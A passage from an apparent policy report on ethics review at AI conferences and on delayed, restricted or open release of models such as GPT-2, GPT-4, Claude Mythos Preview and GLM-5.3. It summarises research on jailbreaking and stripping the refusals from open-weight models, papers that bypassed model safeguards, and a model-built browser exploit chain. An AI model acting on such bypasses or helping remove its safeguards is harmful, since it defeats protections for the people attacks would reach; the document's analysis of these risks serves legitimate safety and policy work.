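More recent experience suggests that neither optional nor compulsory ethics statements work well without further incentives. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, examined one music-technology conference that offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of its 133 papers in 2024 used the page, and eight of those did not discuss potential harms. A second conference made the statement compulsory, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers complied, but many only covered the examples in the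 instructions, such as funding and participants' consent.

Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music models, 20 of which had at least one industry author. Thirteen contained an ethics statement, and the researchers thought many of these read like a defense against expected criticism. Only two papers discussed possible copyright infringement, compared with almost half of the substantive statements at the first conference.

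### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still uses a checklist, which covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. If the checklist is missing, NeurIPS rejects the paper without review. Authors do not have to write a separate section on broader impact, but they are supposed to consider possible harms and can discuss them anywhere in the paper.

They must also follow the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS (2023) introduced three years earlier. Under the code, researchers should consider whether people could foreseeably use their work to injure or kill, and say whether it could help someone commit fraud, harass people or impersonate a public figure. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main purpose is to make weapons deadlier.

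Under the code of ethics, researchers who publish a model with a high risk of misuse should do so "with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. But NeurIPS also wants authors to provide enough information, which can include code and weights, for others to reproduce their results. The code of ethics does not explain what to do when these two aims conflict.

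NeurIPS can reject a paper for violating the code or revoke its publication later, but it rarely does either. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers give advice, and the program committee alone decides whether to accept a paper. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

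The other two leading machine-learning conferences are ICML and ICLR. Barnett and colleagues list ICML among the conferences that give authors an extra page for an ethics or impact statement. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, breaking the instructions to authors can lead to rejection without a full review. At ICLR, reviewers tick a box to flag a paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Some of this increase is probably due to growth in total submissions.

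Some computer-security conferences have stricter written rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the current requirements at six of them. In the table, "conditional" means a conference encourages something or requires it only for certain papers.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Measures to reduce harm | Discussion of dual use |
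|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six venues reserve the right to reject papers that do not deal adequately with ethics, even AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two of guidance. USENIX Security demands the most. Authors must identify who might be affected, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce each harm or list the risks that remain. None requires every paper to discuss misuse, even though security research often produces tools that criminals could use.

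### Recognizing a danger without reducing it

Happe and Cito then examined how researchers report on ethics when their work is clearly dual use. They chose 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce AI agents for hacking. Companies use such agents to test their own networks, but anyone who obtains one can use it to attack somebody else's. An agent can also become more dangerous after publication, because its user can connect it to a newer, better model.

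| What the paper reports | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions to stop the experiment itself from doing damage | 49 | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 | 68% |
| Recognition of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 | 7% |
| Code released to the public | 21 | 39% |
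| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |

Nearly all the researchers took care that their agent did not escape or damage their own systems, but far fewer reported doing anything to protect people from someone else's use of it. Of the 31 papers that recognized dual use, 24 reported no concrete measure, such as restricting access to the code, reporting a newly found weakness to the company responsible, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Nine papers described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none of them mentioned telling the model's developer.

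The papers also give no sign that authors who see a danger are more reluctant to publish their code. Of the 27 papers that published their code or the instructions given to the model, 19 mentioned dual use, compared with 12 of the other 27. With so few papers, this difference could be due to chance.

The audit covers only what researchers reported, and some may have done more. For example, 23 papers do not mention whether the code is available, and some of those authors may have kept it private for safety. When Happe and Cito counted very generously, treating every unreleased program as a deliberate precaution and including even general security advice, the share of papers with some measure against misuse rose to 70%. Their 15% figure is therefore best read as the share of papers in which a reader can find a concrete measure.

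Most of the papers came out before the 2026 rules, and many would have broken them. Only 20 had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. But Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. An author could add a well-written section on misuse and still publish the same code.

Peer review did not seem to make papers much more likely to discuss ethics under the earlier rules. The 19 papers that the audit found only as preprints were, if anything, more likely to do so than the 35 from an index of published work, though this difference could be due to chance.

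### Whether authors change flagged research

The best evidence on whether ethics flags change research comes from Nishi and colleagues, who followed flagged papers after ICLR rejected them. Unusually, ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers, so the researchers could check whether the authors had addressed a reviewer's original concern in the next public version.

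They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Authors often change a paper's title or add coauthors before resubmitting, so the researchers searched a large database for similar papers and compared the likely matches by hand. They confirmed 446 resubmissions and, for each one, compared the parts of the old and new versions that related to the flag.

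In 217 cases (49%), they saw no change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on possible harms or making a claim more modest. Together these make up the 83% in which the research itself stayed the same. In the remaining 76 (17%), the authors had changed their methods or procedures. Some removed identifying information, obtained consent or added safety tests, and others changed who could access the data or what they released.

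To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often responded to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from the version the authors submitted elsewhere. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the rest wrote about technical matters. Reviewers who raised ethical concerns did not always give low scores, and in at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics rated the paper higher than the others did.

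The researchers also invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three agreed. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers" and had mainly added tables and measurements. Another accepted several criticisms as fair but saw peer review as "really about an editorial process". That author had cut the disputed part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labeling. The third compared review to a coin flip and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged. These accounts fit the pattern in the papers, but three interviews are too few to represent the field.

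The 83% figure excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have, so it is not the share of all flags that fail. The researchers found no resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 unsuccessful papers. Flags would have accompanied a real change in 80% of cases if all of those authors had given up because of the flag, and in 4% if none of them had changed anything. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we cannot tell from the study where the true figure lies between them.

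It also leaves out the roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Their authors may have made changes during review, when they had the most to gain from satisfying the reviewers.

Other weaknesses make flags look less or more effective than they are. Nishi and colleagues do not report how many of the flags were justified, and authors have no reason to act on a mistaken one. They also had no comparison group of rejected papers without flags, and authors often improve their methods between submissions, so some of the 76 real changes might have happened anyway. The flags ranged from plagiarism-free data collection to fairness, and Nishi and colleagues do not separately count changes to what authors released.

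### Why reviewers have so little leverage

Reviewers usually see a paper after its authors have chosen the problem, collected the data and finished most of the experiments. Prunkl and colleagues contrast this with funding bodies and the boards that approve research on human subjects, which can object before the work begins. The timing matters less for decisions about release, because authors can still keep code or weights private after finishing a project. But many have already posted a preprint by the time of review, sometimes with the code. Rejecting the paper does not remove these from the internet, and the authors can submit it to another conference whose reviewers will not know about the ethics flag.

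Whether a NeurIPS 2021 submission got an ethics flag also depended heavily on who reviewed it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and that 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

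Ethics specialists often disagreed too. When two of them reviewed the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they split in about 26%. An author can easily use such a split to justify doing nothing about the issue that one reviewer raised.

Some reviewers flagged papers for reasons that had little to do with ethics, such as badly presented results. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers also missed papers that deserved a flag, and in both years the organizers had to find them by searching the submissions for keywords on subjects such as surveillance and the generation of faces or voices.

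Reviewers have the most power when acceptance depends on a specific change. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected another because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that the language technology conference accepted seven papers conditionally and published six. Most of NAACL's conditions concerned consent, approval by an ethics board or the rules of the websites that supplied the data. But a conference could also attach conditions to a release, and ethics reviewers at NeurIPS have sometimes recommended limits on distributing data or code.

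### Proposed reforms and objections to them

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors who resubmit a paper should have to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence and explain whether they changed the research or disagreed with the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess their response without seeing the earlier review or knowing which conference it came from. This would make it harder for authors to escape a concern by submitting elsewhere.

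One objection is that many flags are mistaken, and these could follow a paper from conference to conference. A fresh assessment would reduce this risk, but the authors would still have to defend themselves each time. Conferences would also have to cooperate, because otherwise they could not easily tell whether an author had concealed a flag.

Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics review before researchers collect their data, when they can still change their plans. This would require many reviewers. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to handle up to five papers. At that load, with two reviews per paper, ICLR would need 440 reviewers just for the 1,100 submissions flagged in 2026. Reviewing a plan for each of the 13,321 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2023 would have required more than 5,300 reviewers.

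Universities and companies could do more of this work themselves. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews, citing NeurIPS as an inspiration. Unlike a conference, an employer can stop a project before it starts, but a company may be reluctant to stop one it expects to profit from. Starting early does not guarantee serious thought. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanotechnology researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for funding. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

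Happe and Cito want conferences to make researchers who write about hacking agents explain "what concrete steps prevent" harm and "what residual harm is accepted", including how they will release the code and how defenders can protect themselves. They also want researchers to consider how better models would change the danger. This is the most direct of the proposals for changing releases, because it would no longer be enough for researchers to say they had discussed the risk.

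It would also conflict with reproducibility, because other researchers may be unable to check a result if authors withhold their code. A conference could let a few reviewers run sensitive code in confidence, but this would take time and would not help researchers who want to build on the work later. Authors might also give defenders only general advice, as did most authors in the audit who gave any.

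Other suggestions aim to improve ethics statements and reviewers' flags. Barnett and colleagues want music conferences to require a full page on ethics, show authors good examples, and perhaps collect the page a week before the paper is due. Prunkl and colleagues suggest prizes for good statements, but warn that very detailed instructions produce formulaic answers. Bengio and colleagues recommend training reviewers and searching automatically for sensitive subjects. Since 2023, NeurIPS has improved its flags by requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flag a paper.

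Some people object to giving conferences more power over publication. Computational Complexity warned that rejecting unethical research can be hard to distinguish from rejecting research because someone dislikes its questions or results. Laws and ethical standards also differ between countries, and partly for this reason Luccioni and colleagues prefer guidance to penalties. A conference can also publish a disputed paper with a warning, as a networking conference did in 2015 with a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's web browsers without their knowledge. Readers learn from a warning that the reviewers had serious doubts, but it would not stop people from misusing published code.

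Of these options, conditional acceptance with explicit terms for releasing code or weights seems the most promising. It needs no new institution, applies to few papers, and comes while the authors still want final acceptance. But it works only if the sensitive material is not already public, and only on people who need a conference's approval, which a company doesn't need to put a model's weights on Hugging Face.

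## Delaying, limiting or withholding a release

A company doesn't need reviewers' approval to publish model weights, so it decides for itself what to release, when and to whom. AI researchers traditionally gave these decisions little thought. Shevlane writes that new models have a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific knowledge even though anyone can use them like machines. Since 2019, several developers have tried restricting their releases.

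### Five degrees of restraint

Delay is the mildest restriction. The developer announces a model, keeps the weights for weeks or months, and then publishes them. This gives the developer time to test and defenders time to prepare, but it achieves nothing if nobody uses that time or if another group publishes an equivalent model first. Nobody can take back a release, so there is always some case for waiting. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, warns that applying this reasoning strictly would paralyze research and hold back useful technology.

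A developer can also publish only part of the work, such as a paper without its code or a small model without the large one. Its researchers still get credit for the discovery, and others can learn from it. But the missing part is often what other researchers need to check the result, and a skilled group (or now a coding agent) may be able to rebuild it from what was published.

Under vetted access, the sensitive material goes only to people the publisher or another organization has approved. This suits work that is harmless or harmful depending on who does it. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic points out that a hired security tester and a criminal both break into networks, but they differ in who they are and whose permission they have. A filter that processes only the text of a request can't reliably tell them apart, but someone who checks identities and contracts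 often can. Vetting is slow, however, and favors well-known institutions over small or foreign ones. If recipients get copies of the weights, any one of them can leak the model to everyone else.

Hosted access lets far more people use the model without giving anyone a copy. The developer can also withdraw the model, as AISI points out. But people can open false accounts or trick the model into answering requests it is meant to refuse.

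The strictest options are to disclose nothing, or to announce a model but keep its technical details secret. This secrecy may keep attackers from learning that a method works, but it also keeps that knowledge from defenders, and outsiders cannot check whether the secrecy is justified. Another group may also make the same discovery and publish it.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI combined several of these options in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, which could turn two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news article. Fearing misuse, OpenAI released the model in stages.

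| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 120 million weights | Published a paper and code for running the model, but kept back the training code and key parts of the data |
| May | About 350 million | Offered the two larger versions to selected partners who were working on defenses |
| August | About 770 million | Published a report on possible misuse |
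| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Updated its report and published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Some researchers welcomed the caution, but many were disappointed. Crootof recounts that critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI".

Other people soon reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student, rebuilt the full model and planned to publish it, but decided not to in order to help establish responsible habits in the field. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students from Brown University, published their version in August, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own. They used about $50,000 worth of computing. Leahy's restraint had little effect once others were willing to publish. He later changed course, and in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent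 of GPT-3.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, the 2019 paper that introduced the fake-news model Grover, argued for the opposite policy. In its tests, the best detectors built on other models told Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while a detector built on Grover itself reached 92%. The paper concluded that defenders need strong text generators to catch fakes, so researchers should publish such generators. Crootof reports that the researchers still held back a large version of Grover, partly because of OpenAI's argument, so the model people often cite as the open alternative to GPT-2 was also a limited release.

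Other companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. The startup AI21 Labs published a text generator with 345 million weights, on the grounds that GPT-2 and Grover models of that size were already public. This shows how a staged release can set a standard for others, although AI21 Labs judged its model only against earlier releases.

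In November 2019 OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners had found reasons for concern. Readers in a Cornell University survey rated articles by the full GPT-2 model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but the company did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

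OpenAI could not tell whether the delay had prevented any harm. It might have missed some misuse, because it is hard to tell which model wrote a fake review. However, the Brown students' version had been public since August, and no wave of abuse followed that release either. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, so there was little harm to prevent. The delay did give researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it, which they might not have done otherwise.

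### From staged release to secrecy

OpenAI had published detailed papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 but changed this policy with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report described the model's test results and risks at length but left out its size and design, as well as the hardware, computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

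Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons for the moment and that safety would become more important later. He thought OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake because it made no sense to open-source an extremely powerful AI. He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

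Google DeepMind became more secretive too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer paper, which Google published in 2017. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked papers that might have made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Withholding unflattering comparisons protects a company's reputation but does not make anyone safer, so at least some of these restrictions were commercial.

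Such secrecy now seems to be common. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and what people do with them. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall is not an exact measure of the change in disclosure. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) scored below the average even though they had published model weights.

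Sutskever's forecast was wrong as stated. Nearly four years later, the question is still in dispute, and OpenAI has moved some way back toward openness. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI published its gpt-oss open-weight models that August, and in July 2026 it signed the industry letter supporting open weights. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have published models nearly as good as the best closed ones.

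Sutskever was much more accurate about the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their best models, and OpenAI still warns about others who release theirs. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But a company that sells access to its best model would withhold the weights even if publishing them were safe, so withholding them is not good evidence that Sutskever's safety argument was right.

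### Vetted access to a paper's details

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper that withheld much less. In it, Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed proteins could get past DNA suppliers' checks. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues used openly available tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

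The researchers first warned the makers of the screening software in confidence and spent about ten months working with them on improvements. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the designs judged most likely to still work. The researchers published only after these updates, and their paper explains the weakness and the repair but leaves out the designs and some of the code and methods.

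Researchers who need those details can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. It checks who applicants are and what they plan to do, and those it approves sign an agreement on how they will use the material. Access depends on how hazardous each part is. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep this system running, and the agreement also provides for lifting the restrictions if the information stops being dangerous.

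This arrangement does much to resolve the conflict between safety and reproducibility that conferences have not settled. Qualified scientists can still check the results, and an outside body decides who qualifies. But any reader of the paper learns that the method works, and a specialist with the same open tools could produce similar designs. About 3% of the most likely designs still escaped detection after the repair, so the list remained useful to an attacker.

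The arrangement also relies on few people needing the withheld details. A committee can review a handful of applications from biologists, but it could hardly review one from everyone who wants to use a popular language model. If it let applicants download the weights, it would have to trust each of them to keep the file safe indefinitely.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem of scale in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. The company expected other developers to reach this level soon, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing, to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had anything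 similar.

The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, which is strong evidence that they used their head start but does not show how many patches reached users in time. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable. Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply about 19 weeks from the start of a search to the last installed patch. Patches could therefore have reached most users in time for flaws that defenders found in the first weeks, but not for those found in the summer.

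It is also unclear how much the restriction kept from attackers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, often at lower cost. The security company Aisle claimed its own AI system did better in several tests. If so, the limited release delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped, though the excluded defenders also lost less. This objection is weaker for Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which was Anthropic's main reason for limiting the release.

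Project Glasswing began as a head start, but the limits on the strongest version have become more permanent. Anthropic now sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block much security work. It offers Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organizations. Small teams and volunteers may find it hard to qualify for Mythos 5, even though the software they maintain may run on millions of machines.

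### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed companies. But it withheld the model's weights for the time being. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.2 further for long and complex programming work, and that hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected" (model card, *GLM-5.3*).

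Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai promised to spend about two weeks on security assessments and stronger safeguards, while selected partners got early access. The safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before.

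The delay applied only to the weights. Anyone could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's hosted service from the first day, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. This arrangement is consistent with a safety motive, but it also let Z.ai earn money from the model before other companies could host it.

Z.ai published the weights on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had used the two extra weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, but none of them measures whether the safeguards hold. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

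The plan also had a basic flaw, because the screening and user checks work only on Z.ai's own servers. Axios reported that the company admitted it could not control how people altered or used the model after release. Only the trained refusals remained in the weights, so two weeks of work could improve the open version mainly by strengthening them.

Anthropic tested those refusals in September. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), citing Anthropic's report, says that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of the refusals. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions. Other people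 had posted modified versions within days of the release.

There is less agreement about how capable the model is. The table combines Anthropic's results with those of Z.ai, CAISI and the security company Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports Irregular's results.

| Tester | What the test measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
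|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Exploiting flaws in Chrome's software, with partial credit (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
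| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| Irregular | Completing a long attack at least once | 3 of 13 scenarios | Not given |

GLM-5.3 looks close to the closed models in Anthropic's rows partly because Anthropic compared it with a model from April. The other two testers used newer models, and CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models overall. The testers also counted success differently, but they agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for an open-weight model. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking up to that point, and Irregular had not recorded a better result from any other. In one of Anthropic's trials, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page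 that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

Anthropic acknowledges in its analysis that these abilities also help defenders. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by mid-August, over 1,000 of them serious, and that the company offered to scan open-source projects. KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and anyone who can afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for a hosted model. That comparison leaves out the privacy of running the model oneself, which Saxe expects to attract criminals. Attackers can also rent the hardware, and Vonk writes that "a rental bill" has replaced an access program for vetted defenders as the barrier to entry.

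So far there is little evidence of serious harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6, more than five weeks after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators often cannot identify the model behind an attack, and five weeks is a short time for an attack to be prepared, discovered and traced.

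The delay may have been long enough to run tests, but it was probably too short to give defenders much protection, since in Commey's example they rarely finish within two weeks. Z.ai's main contribution was to set a precedent, as a leading developer of open-weight models, by accepting that hacking ability can be a reason to delay a release.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Almost every restriction on a valuable model also helps its developer commercially, so a company can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy it wants for other reasons. Crootof calls this the pretext problem and proposes that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge the reasons and criticize any that aren't credible.

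A safety explanation for withholding details is more convincing when those details would add to the danger the developer describes. The *Science* paper left out the details that would help someone evade screening, and published the rest. The GPT-4 report fits a safety explanation less well, because it withheld the number of weights in a hosted model, which is of no use to a swindler but might help a competitor. OpenAI could reply that details of the training method would help others build equally dangerous models, as GPT-3's published methods did. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the method, but a weaker one for withholding the general nature of the data, which outsiders need to know to study bias or copyright.

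It also matters who controls access. Microsoft handed control of its sensitive details to IBBIS, so it cannot use the restriction to keep out a competitor. Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos, and OpenAI chose its GPT-2 partners. Both companies may have chosen well, but outsiders have to trust that they did.

A restriction meant for safety should also depend on what the developer learns. OpenAI's staged release was at least compatible with this, because the company watched for misuse between stages. Z.ai said at the outset that the weights would be public "in two weeks", according to SemiAnalysis, which quoted its launch post. If the company had already settled the date, a bad test result might not have changed it. Z.ai would have been more convincing if it had published in advance which results would lead to a longer delay.

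People sometimes judge whether a company's stated reason for a restriction is sincere by how much the restriction costs it, assuming that a company wouldn't lose money for a pretext. That cost is hard to measure. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3 and the delay, but they had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June, and one day's fall could have many causes. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Mythos Preview, but it also got publicity for having a model too dangerous to sell, and critics made the same complaint about the publicity around GPT-2.

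Independent tests are more useful because they can show whether the danger is real, whatever the company's motives. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, warns that Anthropic profits from the view that closed models are safer, and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's report alone. But CAISI, which sells no models, also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking. It is therefore reasonable to accept that Z.ai had a real danger to consider, but to doubt that its response was adequate.

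Outsiders cannot do any of this for a model or paper they don't know exists. A researcher whose employer blocks a paper usually cannot show it to anyone else, and the public learned of DeepMind's rules only because staff talked to a newspaper. A company could let a government testing institute or another independent body examine the withheld work in confidence and publish a short judgment on whether the stated danger is real, so that the public would not have to take the company's word for it.

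## Safeguards and license terms built into an open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only protections against harm are those built into the weights or the license. Trained refusals mainly deter casual misusers, because anyone willing to train the model further can remove them. Researchers are now testing protections that are harder to remove.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

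If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals reveals no knowledge of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on versions without most of the biology that might help someone make a weapon.

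A simple program set aside every document that contained two or more technical terms from a prepared list. The strictest filter dropped all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter had a small language model review the suspect documents in the final phase and restore those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

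The researchers then asked the models fairly harmless questions about biology related to weapons. When the models could not get hints from a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens. These models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after initial training.

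However, a filtered model could still answer questions when given a document containing the answer, so connecting it to a search engine may restore much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get, because the set of questions and documents they used cost its makers over $200,000 and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to collect. Their models were also small and had no training in following instructions, and the biology tests were all multiple-choice.

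OpenAI had less success with a weaker filter. When it trained gpt-oss, it removed some text about weapons and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. They found no clear difference in biology. Halving the material may be too little, but outsiders can rarely check such explanations. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training because of competition and copyright.

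Some developers of biological models filter their data too. Evo 2, an open model described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. When asked for the genetic sequences of human viruses, Evo 2 produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *Protein Set Transformer* lists similar exclusions in the first Evo model and in ESM3-open, a model of proteins.

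*The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that leaving out these viruses also made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses, which researchers need for legitimate work. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that people could sometimes recover the excluded knowledge after release.

Filtering training data seems to work better for some subjects than for others. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic. Filtering is also a poor way to prevent general behavior such as insulting people, which requires no special knowledge. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the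 same knowledge.

### Training a model to resist alteration

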